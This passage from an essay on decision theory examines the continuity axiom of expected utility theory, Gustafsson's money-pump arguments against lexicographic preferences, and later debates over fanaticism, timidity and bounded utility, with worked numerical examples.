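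Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require an agent to accept every trade. If it did, an agent who looked ahead would see that accepting the first trade leads to the final loss, and would refuse that trade. Still, an agent who stops at any point could have had more by stopping later. He concludes that forgoing a sure benefit can't by itself be a sign of irrationality, although paying for what one could have kept for free can be.

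Continuity does not guarantee safety from a sure loss in infinite settings either. *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993) concerns Leonard Savage's theory, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences and includes its own continuity condition. The paper gives an example of an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms but is willing to exchange an option for one that is certain to turn out worse.

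For example, suppose that chance picks a positive whole number, and that each particular number has probability zero, which Savage's theory allows. Under one option, the agent loses 1/n units of utility if the number is n, so the agent is certain to lose something. But for any positive amount, only finitely many numbers give a larger loss, and together they have probability zero. The expected loss is therefore zero, and the agent is indifferent between this option and one with no loss.

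Finally, the probabilities have to be real numbers. If one of the gambles carried an infinitesimal risk of death, D/d could be infinite, and no real M would exceed it, so no ordinary expected utility maximiser would match the lexicographic agent's choices. The agent would still maximise expected utility in a number system with infinitesimals, so the backward reasoning would still protect it from a sure loss in a finite problem.

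The proof rules out only sure losses. It leaves open whether an exploiter could make the agent lose with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and Gustafsson's own argument for continuity is based on that possibility.

### Stochastic Leximin

Gustafsson accepts that violating continuity need not lead to a sure loss. His example is a rule he calls Stochastic Leximin, and he cites Kacper Kowalczyk's unpublished 2020 manuscript, "Pumping Discontinuity", for the claim that the rule avoids such a loss.

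Someone who follows the rule first compares the probabilities of the worst possible outcome and prefers the lottery in which it is lower. If these are equal, they compare the probabilities of the second-worst outcome, and so on up the ranking. (Gustafsson's printed definition prefers the lottery with the greater probability at the first difference, which must be a slip, since it would rank a sure bad outcome above a sure good one.) Here are three lotteries in the order that the rule ranks them:

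| Lottery | Death | One bar | Two bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Y | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Z | 11% | 0% | 89% |

Z comes last because it has the highest risk of death, even though it offers the most candy on average. X and Y have the same risk of death, and X ranks first because it is less likely to yield only one bar.

The candy lover would rank these lotteries in the same way, but Stochastic Leximin is more extreme. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, survival with no candy, and a gamble that gives two bars with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. The candy lover prefers the gamble to one bar for sure, because it gives 1.8 bars on average and nobody dies. Someone who follows Stochastic Leximin takes the sure bar unless the gamble is certain to give two. They are lexi-pessimists about every three outcomes they rank strictly, so they violate continuity as often as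 possible.

These preferences nevertheless satisfy the other three axioms. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks all the differences between their probabilities by the same factor. The lowest outcome at which they differ stays the same, and the same lottery still gives it the lower probability, so the preference between them is unchanged, as independence requires.

The finite-problem proof applies here too. For X, Y and Z, let two bars have utility 0, one bar −1 and death −M. The largest difference in the chance of one bar is 0.3 and the smallest difference in the risk of death is 0.01, so any M above 0.3/0.01 = 30 gives the right ranking. With M = 31, the expected utilities are −3.3, −3.4 and −3.41. With M = 30, Y and Z would tie.

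### Why observation cannot refute continuity

An economist watching the candy lover's choices would be in the same position as the exploiter, because for any finite record of those choices, some finite M would explain it.

This is why Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, call continuity a "basic (and empirically untestable) regularity condition". They contrast it with completeness, transitivity and independence, which they see as behavioural properties that correspond to kinds of rationality.

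Two choices can show that continuity holds for a given triple of outcomes, though no finite set of choices can show that it fails, so "untestable" is a little strong. For example, if someone accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a second candy bar but refuses a one-in-ten risk, those choices provide both of the probabilities the axiom requires.

Continuity can also have testable consequences when combined with assumptions other than the usual three. In *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, Mononen considers an agent who, when comparing two lotteries with the same probability tree, ignores the outcomes they have in common. He proves that if such an agent's preferences are also continuous, the agent maximises expected utility. So if we assume that someone ignores common outcomes in this way, and then observe them violating expected utility theory, their preferences can't be continuous.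 This theorem's continuity condition is stronger than the candy lover's axiom, because it covers small changes in prizes as well as in probabilities.

### What independence needs to produce continuity

No observation can refute continuity, but *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) includes a warning from research on measurement against assuming it for convenience without further thought. The warning concerns solvability, the requirement that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. The researchers who gave it had once thought that weakening solvability was largely a technical matter, but later found that it changed the results considerably. According to another remark in the paper, the main empirical meaning of continuity lies in the solvability condition that it implies.

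Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, shows how much must be added to independence to get continuity, assuming completeness, transitivity, finitely many outcomes and the form of independence that covers indifference. With three outcomes, it is enough that the agent is indifferent between at least one pair of different lotteries. With n outcomes, it is enough that there are n − 1 equally good lotteries that don't all lie in a flat of fewer than n − 2 dimensions. For four outcomes, this means three equally good lotteries that don't lie on one line.

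The reason is geometrical. If two lotteries are equally good, independence implies that all lotteries on the line through them are equally good. It also implies that the lotteries on any parallel line are as good as each other. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle, and these parallel lines fill it. Lotteries on one side of a line are better than those on it, and lotteries on the other side are worse. A second tier therefore cannot break any ties, because two lotteries that tie on the first tier lie on the same line and are equally good.

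The candy lover is never indifferent between two different lotteries over two bars, one bar and death, because any two of these lotteries with the same risk of death and the same expected amount of candy have all the same probabilities. If we add a fourth outcome, three bars, the candy lover is indifferent between two bars for certain and a fair coin toss between one bar and three. But all the lotteries that are as good as two bars for certain lie on a single line, so they don't meet Bauch's condition.

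The condition is equivalent to continuity only because independence extends each indifference across the whole space. Bauch shows this with an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries that give a particular outcome with probability ½ and otherwise has lexicographic preferences. This agent has many equally good lotteries but violates independence and every standard version of continuity.

*Expected utility, independence, and continuity* (Ozbek, 2023) uses another condition that requires only certain cases of indifference. For any two outcomes other than the worst, there must be two equally good lotteries that differ only in the chances of those two outcomes and the worst one. One lottery must give a higher chance of the first outcome, and the other a higher chance of the second. For instance, someone might be indifferent between an 80% chance of one candy bar and a 40% chance of two,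 with death otherwise in both lotteries. The candy lover wouldn't be, because the second lottery carries three times the risk of death.

Ozbek's condition is enough to derive expected utility theory even when independence is replaced by two weaker forms. One says that mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. The other says that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Without the continuity condition, these two requirements don't imply independence. For example, a more reckless candy lover might first compare the chance of two bars given survival, and consider the chance of survival only to break ties. These preferences satisfy both weaker forms but violate independence. So assuming continuity can make part of the independence axiom unnecessary.

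Ozbek (2021) kept independence in full and replaced continuity with two other conditions. Under monotonicity, shifting probability towards better outcomes always makes a lottery better. Under substitution, every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. He also uses substitution in *Expected Utility* (2024), but there he weakens independence to cover only indifference and fifty-fifty mixtures, so substitution for single outcomes is no longer enough. Every lottery must be exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst.

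Ozbek cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva as evidence that people violate both requirements. The experiment used price lists, in which a subject makes a series of choices between a fixed option and one that gets better from row to row. A subject who switches once between two rows may still have an exact equivalent somewhere between them, so a price list can count against the existence of an equivalent only under further assumptions.

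## 2022: Gustafsson's argument that comes close to a money pump

Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses trades that the agent is almost certain to lose from. He describes one for the lexi-optimist and one for the lexi-pessimist. In each, the agent pays a fixed price for a change in probability, which the exploiter can make as small as they like.

### A price for a tiny chance of the best outcome

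The lexi-optimist prefers ApC to B for every p strictly between 0 and 1. In the patient example, A is a cure for a fatal illness, B is death after one day of pain and C is death after two days of pain. To exploit this patient, we need a price they would pay.

Gustafsson gets the price from a premise he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference. It says that if X ≻ Y, then there is a sweetening Y⁺ of Y such that X ≻ Y⁺ ≻ Y. A sweetening is the opposite of a souring: a copy that is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about, and otherwise the same. Suppose the patient wants to leave money to a daughter, but would rather avoid a day of pain than leave her another $100. Let C⁺ be C with an extra $100 for the daughter. Then

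B ≻ C⁺ ≻ C.

Since the patient prefers any chance of a cure to B, transitivity gives

ApC ≻ C⁺ for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump is a single offer based on this preference. The patient starts with C⁺. For $100, a seller offers a treatment that cures with probability q and otherwise does nothing. If the patient refuses, they get C⁺. If they pay, they get AqC, which they prefer. They would pay if q were one in ten, and they would pay if it were 1 in 10^1000. (To produce a chance that small, the seller could toss a fair coin 3,322 times and provide the cure only if every toss landed heads.)

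The price stays at $100 whatever the value of q, because it only has to be small enough to keep C⁺ worse than B, and that comparison doesn't involve q. An expected utility maximiser would also pay something for any chance of a cure, but the most they would pay falls as the chance gets smaller. If the cure is worth $10 million to them, they would pay up to $10 for a one-in-a-million chance and up to one cent for a one-in-a-billion chance.

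The seller can expect a profit even if the cure is expensive. If the cure costs $10 million to provide, the offer costs the seller less than $100 on average whenever q is below 1 in 100,000.

### A price for removing a tiny risk of the worst outcome

For the lexi-pessimist, take the candy lover, who prefers one bar (B) to every gamble between two bars (A) and death (C). The premise about prices is now Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which the money pumps for the other axioms also use. Since A ≻ B, there is a souring A⁻ of A that is still better than B. Let A⁻ be two bars minus one cent. Then

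A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ AqC for every q strictly between 0 and 1,

and transitivity gives A⁻ ≻ AqC.

In the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the candy lover starts with AqC, a gamble that almost certainly gives two bars but carries a small risk of death. The exploiter offers to replace it with two bars for certain, for one cent. The candy lover pays, however close q, the probability of getting two bars, is to 1. They would even give up the second bar, since they prefer one bar for certain to the gamble.

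Here is what each agent gets if the improbable event has a chance of one in a million:

| Agent and choice | With probability 0.999999 | With probability 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient refuses | Two days of pain, then death | Two days of pain, then death |
| Patient pays | The same, with $100 less | A cure, with $100 less |
| Candy lover refuses | Two bars | Death |
| Candy lover pays | Two bars minus a cent | Two bars minus a cent |

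In the middle column, paying leaves each agent with what they would have had anyway, minus the price. Neither trade is a sure loss, because of the outcomes in the last column. As the improbable event becomes less likely, the outcomes in the middle column become more likely but never certain. If the treatment had no chance of working, the patient would be paying $100 for nothing and would refuse.

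### The principle that condemns the payment

Ordinary money-pump arguments need a principle that says it is irrational for the agent to pay. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Unexploitability. In his argument for continuity, he replaces it with a stronger principle, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Both apply to an agent who knows the whole decision problem in advance and has exactly one plan that amounts to refusing all of the exploiter's offers.

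| | Unexploitability | Limit Unexploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking away gives | X | X |
| X⁻ is | A souring of X, and worse than X | A souring of X, worse than X, and certainly inferior to it by a fixed positive amount ε |
| The other plan gives | X⁻ | A lottery that is arbitrarily likely to be X⁻ |
| A rational agent | Does not follow the other plan | Does not follow the other plan |

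Gustafsson needs the stronger principle because some preferences that violate continuity, such as Stochastic Leximin, never violate the ordinary one. He concedes that the two principles may not be equally plausible, but he still finds the stronger one compelling. An exploiter can get a fixed amount of money from the agent while taking only an arbitrarily small chance of having to hand something over.

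Gustafsson calls the result almost a money-pump argument because the seller in the Lexi-Optimist Pump may have to provide the cure. The agent's less-than-certain loss is not the only problem, since his fallback for agents who care only about indivisible things also produces a loss only some of the time. With the fallback, however, the agent gains nothing the rest of the time, so the exploiter risks nothing.

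Gustafsson treats this difference as important elsewhere in his book. He discusses a scheme against cyclic preferences in which the agent can end up with any one of three options, minus a payment, and could have had that option for free. He rejects the scheme because the exploiter might have to give something up, and because the agent might end up with something they prefer to what they started with. Both are also possible when the patient buys the treatment. The continuity argument therefore depends on the claim, which a lexi-optimist denies, that these possibilities stop mattering when their probability is low enough.

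Kosonen credits Gustafsson with money-pump arguments for all four axioms in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), an Oxford thesis completed shortly before his book appeared. She says such arguments are meant to show that an agent is vulnerable to a sure loss, but this description is too strong for his continuity argument. She considers both continuity and independence money pumps against agents who ignore very small probabilities, and singles out the independence pump as a difficult challenge for them.

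### The other premises

The full argument uses these premises:

- Completeness, transitivity and independence for strict preferences. Together, they exclude every way of violating continuity except lexi-optimism and lexi-pessimism. Transitivity is also a step in both derivations.
- Unidimensional Continuity of Preference and Unidimensional Continuity of Dispreference, which supply the prices.
- Limit Unexploitability, which makes paying irrational.
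- The possibility of both pumps.
- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If there is a possible situation in which a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then some requirement of rationality rules out that combination in every situation.

Gustafsson uses the last principle to answer people who point out that nobody will ever offer them these trades. He holds that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether an agent is rational can't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter.

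Gustafsson's list of assumptions doesn't include backward induction or the principle that only the part of a decision tree that can still be reached matters. The money pump for independence needs both, but the continuity pumps need neither because the agent makes only one choice and has no later choices to predict. For the same reason, the agent can't escape the pump by making a plan and sticking to it. Disputes about foresight and resolute choice still matter indirectly, because the argument relies on independence, which Gustafsson defends with a standard money pump.

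The argument needs independence only to exclude other ways of violating continuity. If an agent has the lexi-pessimist pattern of preferences over some triple of outcomes, the pump follows from transitivity and the existence of a price. So it also works on the certainty-seeker, who refuses any risk of death when a safe option is available but otherwise maximises expected utility. A certainty-seeker who holds two bars with a one-in-a-billion risk of death will pay to remove the risk completely.

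### Twenty halvings

In Gustafsson's pump, the lexi-pessimist eliminates the risk with a single payment. A repeated version, which is not Gustafsson's own example, shows more clearly how this agent differs from an expected utility maximiser.

Suppose a lexi-pessimist faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, and an exploiter offers to halve the risk for $1. After each purchase, the exploiter offers to halve the remaining risk for another $1. Suppose also that the agent has no other way to use the money to stay alive. The lexi-pessimist accepts every offer. After 20 purchases, they have paid $20, and the remaining risk is

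1/1,000,000 × 1/2^20 = 1/1,048,576,000,000,

or slightly less than one in a trillion.

The first dollar removes a risk of one in two million, and the twentieth removes a risk of about one in a trillion. Even if the lexi-pessimist kept buying forever, the purchases after the twentieth would together remove no more risk than the twentieth alone. After 1,000 purchases, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 10^307. But the lexi-pessimist is as willing to make the twenty-first purchase as the first, and would spend their last dollar on another.

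An expected utility maximiser eventually stops buying. Let L be the loss from death, measured in dollars, and suppose that every dollar spent counts equally. The nth purchase reduces the risk of death by 1/(1,000,000 × 2^n), so it is worth L/(1,000,000 × 2^n) dollars. The agent buys as long as this is more than $1.

| Loss from death | Purchases | Total paid | Risk left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
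| $10 million | 3 | $3 | 1 in 8 million |
| $1 billion | 9 | $9 | 1 in 512 million |
| $1 trillion | 19 | $19 | 1 in 524 billion |
| Lexi-pessimist, after 20 offers | 20 | $20 | 1 in 1.05 trillion |

With a loss of $10 million, for example, the third purchase is worth $1.25 and the fourth about 63 cents, so the agent stops after three.

Making 20 purchases doesn't show that someone is a lexi-pessimist. A person who assigns death a loss of $2 trillion would also make all 20, but would refuse the twenty-first.

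Halving the risk never removes it, so a certainty-seeker compares the options by expected utility and stops paying at the same point as the corresponding expected utility maximiser. But if the exploiter then offered to remove the remaining risk completely, the certainty-seeker would pay for that.

The exploiter can use a similar scheme against the lexi-optimist. Suppose the patient can buy a one-in-two-million chance of a cure for $1, then an extra one-in-four-million chance for another $1, and so on, with the extra chance halving each time. The patient will keep buying, even though the total chance of a cure will never reach one in a million.

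### Is it just insurance?

In each of these trades, the lexi-pessimist gets something for the money, since paying $1 makes death less likely. The candidate with cyclic preferences, by contrast, pays $20 and has the same contract as before.

Buying insurance has the same structure. Suppose the owner of a $300,000 house faces a 1 in 3,000 chance each year that it will burn down, and pays $150 a year to insure it. In 2,999 years out of 3,000, we would expect the insurance only to leave the owner $150 poorer. This doesn't make the owner irrational, or the insurer an exploiter. So the candy lover's payment can't be irrational just because it brings an almost certain loss.

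A defender of the argument can reply that insurance is reasonable as long as what the owner will pay depends on the risk. If the chance of a fire fell to 1 in 3 billion and the premium stayed at $150, the owner would cancel the policy, but the lexi-pessimist would keep paying at any positive risk.

This reply works for houses because a house has a price, but it is less clear that it works for death. The candy lover does consider the size of the risk, since they would choose a larger reduction over a smaller one at the same price. They deny only that a reduction can be too small to be worth a dollar. We can call this disproportionate only if we assume that the value of a dollar is some fraction of the value of a life.

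*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) quotes a 1966 passage in which Kenneth Arrow illustrated continuity with an option that carries a small risk of death. He defended the axiom as a "harmless simplification" that is almost inevitable when formalising a real-life problem. That is a good reason to use the axiom in an economic model, but it doesn't give the candy lover a reason to stop paying.

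### Problems with the principle's wording

Limit Unexploitability fits the Lexi-Optimist Pump well because the patient who walks away gets C⁺, and the treatment is arbitrarily likely to lead to C, which is C⁺ minus $100.

It fits the Lexi-Pessimist Pump less well. If the candy lover walks away, they get the gamble AqC. A souring of AqC would be the same gamble with a cent less, A⁻qC⁻. But if they pay, they get A⁻ for certain. This is a different lottery from A⁻qC⁻, however close q is to 1, and there is no chance that it will turn into a souring of AqC.

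We can repair the principle by comparing final outcomes instead of lotteries. Under the repaired version, a rational agent doesn't follow a plan that is arbitrarily likely to lead to the final outcome they would have had by walking away, minus ε. This covers both pumps and seems to be what Gustafsson has in mind, since he describes AqC as arbitrarily likely to result in the same final outcome as A.

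The words "arbitrarily likely" cause a further difficulty, because q is a fixed number in any one decision problem. Many expected utility maximisers would pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the principle isn't meant to rule that out. It has to apply to a series of decision problems in which the price stays the same while the risk approaches zero, and rule out paying in all of them.

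But Preferential Invulnerability is about a single possible situation in which an agent is forced to be irrational. In each problem in the series, the candy lover makes a choice that some expected utility maximiser would also make, so none of these choices has to be irrational on its own. To complete the argument, we would have to extend Preferential Invulnerability to cover patterns of choice across different situations. This may be reasonable, but it goes beyond the idea that rationality doesn't depend on luck.

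The series also has to keep the outcomes the same. The principle as Gustafsson states it fixes the price but not the prize. If an expected utility maximiser sees no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, then for any chance q, however small, there is a prize good enough that they would pay $100 for a chance q of getting it. They are arbitrarily likely to end up with nothing but a $100 loss, so they violate the principle as stated, even though they satisfy all four axioms. If we want the principle to support expected utility theory without ruling out unlimited utilities, we have to add that the prize stays the same while its probability shrinks. The size of the disaster in the Lexi-Pessimist Pump has to stay the same too.

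### How close the principle is to continuity

With these repairs, the principle requires that at some q below 1, the candy lover doesn't prefer A⁻ to AqC. By completeness, AqC is then at least as good as A⁻ at that q. By independence, raising q a little makes AqC strictly better than A⁻. So some gamble between two bars and death has to be better than two bars minus a cent.

This requirement is the half of the continuity axiom that the candy lover violates, applied to the outcomes A, A⁻ and C. For the patient, the principle likewise requires that some chance of a cure be too small to justify giving up C⁺. That requirement is the other half of continuity, applied to A, C⁺ and C.

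Limit Unexploitability is continuity for cases in which two of the three outcomes differ only by a payment. The rest of the argument extends it to other cases. For example, if some gamble between two bars and death is better than two bars minus a cent, and two bars minus a cent is better than one bar, then the gamble is better than one bar. This extension takes only one application of transitivity, so nearly everything controversial about continuity is also controversial about Limit Unexploitability.

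Hammond's requirement of continuous behaviour has the same weakness, but Gustafsson's pumps have the advantage of involving someone who hands over money. A person who is unsure about continuity in the abstract may be quite sure they wouldn't pay $100 for a 1 in 10^1000 chance of anything.

The candy lover, though, can accept the ordinary Principle of Unexploitability and still reject this one, because they never pay for exactly what they could have kept for free. An agent with cyclic preferences who accepts the ordinary principle is in a worse position, because their preferences lead them to break it.

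### Infinite differences

The candy lover can explain why they keep paying by saying that death is infinitely worse than losing a cent. The patient can likewise say that a cure is infinitely better than an extra $100 for the daughter. Gustafsson considers this objection for the lexi-optimist. If an agent prefers A to C by an infinite amount, it is not clearly irrational to pay for a chance of A, however small.

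His reply is that such an agent should presumably be willing to pay any finite amount, and not just a small one. In a model with two tiers, this follows directly. Let the cure be (1, 0) and death be (0, 0), and let each dollar be worth one unit on the second tier. If the patient pays $1 million for a chance q of the cure, the result is

(q, −1,000,000),

which is better than (0, 0) for every positive q. Replacing the million with a trillion makes no difference. Gustafsson finds it fanatical to pay arbitrarily large amounts for arbitrarily small increases in the chance of getting A, and he points out that Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem.

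The reply should worry people who refuse to risk death for candy but have never considered how much they would pay to avoid a tiny risk. For someone who already thinks death is infinitely worse than losing money, it only restates their view with larger numbers, since that view never depended on the price being low.

A lexi-pessimist can refuse some very high prices if losing all their money would make them more likely to die. The payment then counts on the first tier as well as the second, so they pay only if the trade lowers their overall risk of death. But the pump still works when they give up something that doesn't affect their survival, such as candy.

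Gustafsson concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may be what justifies this fanatical behaviour. He concludes that his argument seems compelling if the agent has no such differences, or at least none that are rationally permissible.

This concession is larger than it may seem. Shakerinava and colleagues emphasise that, by Hausner's theorem, an agent who violates only continuity must have lexicographic preferences. A difference on a higher tier is infinitely large compared with any difference on a lower one, so an agent with no infinite differences needs only one tier and already satisfies continuity.

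Hausner's theorem requires the form of independence that covers indifference, so an agent who violates that form might violate continuity without having infinite differences. But Gustafsson has a money pump against violations of that form too. If we set aside agents with infinite differences and those his other pumps already exploit, nobody is left for the continuity pumps to persuade.

The argument therefore depends on the phrase about what rationality allows. If infinite differences in preference are irrational, the candy lover can't use them as an excuse, and the pumps show what is wrong with her preferences. But given the other axioms, saying that infinite differences are irrational is the same as saying that rationality requires continuity. The pumps can't establish this on their own, since the candy lover's defence against them is that some differences really are infinite.

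They can still help someone work out their own preferences. Many people would say that no amount of candy is worth any risk of death. If they would also refuse to pay for the twentieth halving, even when they couldn't spend the dollar on anything else that might keep them alive, they aren't lexi-pessimists.

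## The 2020s: tiny probabilities and the cost of keeping or dropping continuity

Gustafsson's last reply to the lexi-optimist was that paying any sum for any chance of a cure is fanatical. This objection supports continuity only if agents who satisfy the axiom can avoid the same objection, and many of them can't.

### Two meanings of fanaticism

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) raised the fanaticism problem against a two-tier lexicographic rule for choosing when the world might contain infinite value. An agent who follows the rule first maximises the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad, then breaks ties by choosing the act with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite. Under the rule, if an act raised the probability of an infinite good by 0.00000000000001%, the agent ought to do it even if it was certain to wipe out a million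 human species.

Bostrom argued that the far-fetched ways of reaching infinite value would leave ordinary considerations to decide only if they cancelled exactly, which would be almost miraculous when their probabilities are based on hunches and loose analogies.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same claim recklessness, and use "infinity obsession" for the kind of fanaticism that worried Bostrom, which concerns infinite goods. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, also separates the two, which are easy to confuse. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*,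 defines fanaticism in terms of a "sufficiently good outcome", which fits Wilkinson's sense, but illustrates it with a one-in-a-googolplex chance of creating infinitely many happy people.

The difference lies in the order of "every" and "some". Take a sure good v:

- Wilkinson's fanatic: for every probability p, there is some prize V such that V with probability p is better than v.
- The lexi-optimist: there is some prize V such that, for every probability p, V with probability p is better than v.

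Let the sure good be worth 1 unit. Someone who maximises expected value and sees no upper limit to a prize's value is a fanatic of the first kind. The patient who would accept any chance of a cure is a fanatic of the second kind.

| Chance of the prize | Prize the expected value maximiser needs | Prize the patient needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 1,000 units | The cure |
| 1 in a million | More than a million units | The cure |
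| 1 in 10^100 | More than 10^100 units | The cure |

If the prize is fixed at a million units, an expected value maximiser stops preferring the gamble to one unit for certain when the chance of winning falls to one in a million. Continuity requires only that this happen at some chance above zero. So this agent satisfies the axiom, at least for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but is still a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense.

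An agent can also violate continuity without being a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense. Suppose a candy lover doesn't care about getting more than ten bars. A 1 in 20 chance of any amount of candy is then worth at most half a bar, so the candy lover prefers one bar for certain and is not a fanatic. But the candy lover violates continuity by refusing any risk of death, however small, for a second bar.

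The same comparison works for losses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines negative fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite loss and any probability, some other finite loss is so bad that taking the first for certain is better than risking the second with that probability. The second loss can vary with the probability, whereas for the lexi-pessimist the same loss is bad enough at every probability.

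If fanaticism means giving up a sure good for a minute chance of something enormous, many agents who satisfy all four axioms are fanatical too. If it means that a particular prize never becomes too improbable to pursue, the charge does single out the lexi-optimist, but it only restates the violation of continuity.

Infinity obsession may still be worse than fanaticism about finite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant future in which people are rightly confident that no technology can produce infinite value. They can use their resources to build a superb but finite utopia or to research ways of achieving infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably put nearly everything into the research, even as they grow steadily more certain that it will fail. They will stop only if they become completely certain, which may never happen. People fanatical only about finite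 prizes would stop once the chance of success was too low for the size of the prize.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a deathbed story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with probability less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

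Each trade looks excellent, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any ranking of lotteries must have one of the following features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. This holds however strictly we define "slight".
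- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough increase in payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A chain of such improvements can therefore lead from a sure payoff to a much larger one with any positive probability, however small. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the ranking is reckless. Small steps also add up to a large change in Temkin's sequence of incomes, but there each step lowers the income by a dollar, while each of the devil's offers gives up some probability for a larger payoff.

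Bounded utility is the standard way to be timid without giving up any of the axioms. For example, suppose x extra years have utility x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it.

| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.499 |
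| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.993022 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 0.993 | 9,930,210 | 0.992922 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Below 10^−21 | Above 10^49,978 | Below 10^−21 |

This person stops after six trades, and the devil can't tempt them into a seventh by raising the payoff. Even a payoff with a utility of 1 would be worth only 0.993021 at the seventh ticket's probability, slightly less than the sixth ticket. The person also isn't a fanatic, because one year for certain has utility 1/1,001 and no prize can beat that at a chance of 1 in 1,001 or less.

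Dropping continuity is another way to be timid. Someone who first maximises the chance of getting any extra life, and uses the number of years only to break ties, refuses the devil's first trade. They would refuse it for any number of years, even if the probability dropped by only a trillionth of a percent. The person with bounded utility takes six trades because they lose interest in longer lives only when the payoff is already enormous.

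### What bounded utility costs

Several objections to timidity apply to both of these people. Beckstead and Thomas consider a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Suppose we can change it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This seems a clear improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the large number by ten and subtracting one from the small number. After 1,000 rounds, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. In some cases of this form, a timid agent must reject the overall change, and so must reject at least one of the steps. But each step saves only one fewer life in an unlikely case, and vastly more lives in a case that is 99 times as likely.

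Bounded utility also has problems of its own. Suppose the utility of 10^10 years of happy life is already extremely close to the upper bound. One coin toss gives either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery. Another gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The extra second of misery can outweigh the 10^70-fold increase in happy years, making the first gamble better. Lexicographic preferences don't have to produce this result, because values within each tier can be unbounded.

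Wilkinson also objects that if value adds up across everyone who ever lives, how close we are to the limit depends on people whom our choice doesn't affect. Suppose we apply the utility function from the devil's deals to the total number of happy lives. One option creates 1,000 happy lives for certain, and the other has an even chance of creating 3,000. If there are no other happy lives, the first option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.375. But if a million happy people lived in ancient Egypt, the first option adds about 1 millionth to expected utility and the second adds about 1.5 millionths, so the gamble is now better. Which option we should choose therefore depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although neither option affects them.

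Bounding utility also fails to rule out a preference for long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was as bad as our present. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good. Another gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, total utility is already close to its upper bound, so benefiting everyone adds almost no utility. The second policy may therefore have higher expected utility, even though it almost certainly does nothing.

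Someone who is unsure whether value is bounded may still become a fanatic. Suppose that they and every moral theory they take seriously rank lotteries by expected utility, and that they follow the theories whenever the theories agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of these functions is unbounded and the theories agree on which payoffs are good, the sum is unbounded too. This holds even if they have only 1% confidence in the unbounded theory. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty this way.

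### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The objection about ancient Egypt relies on a principle that Russell calls Separability. Under this principle, if X is better than Y, then X is still better after we add the same unaffected lives elsewhere to both, even if we are uncertain about those lives. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, fanatics can't consistently accept Separability either.

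His proof uses a version of the St Petersburg gamble. Toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third and so on. A separate bonus coin determines the results of two other lotteries:

| Bonus coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1 life | Twice W's number, minus 1 | Twice W's number |
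| Tails | Twice W's number, minus 1 | 1 life | Twice W's number |

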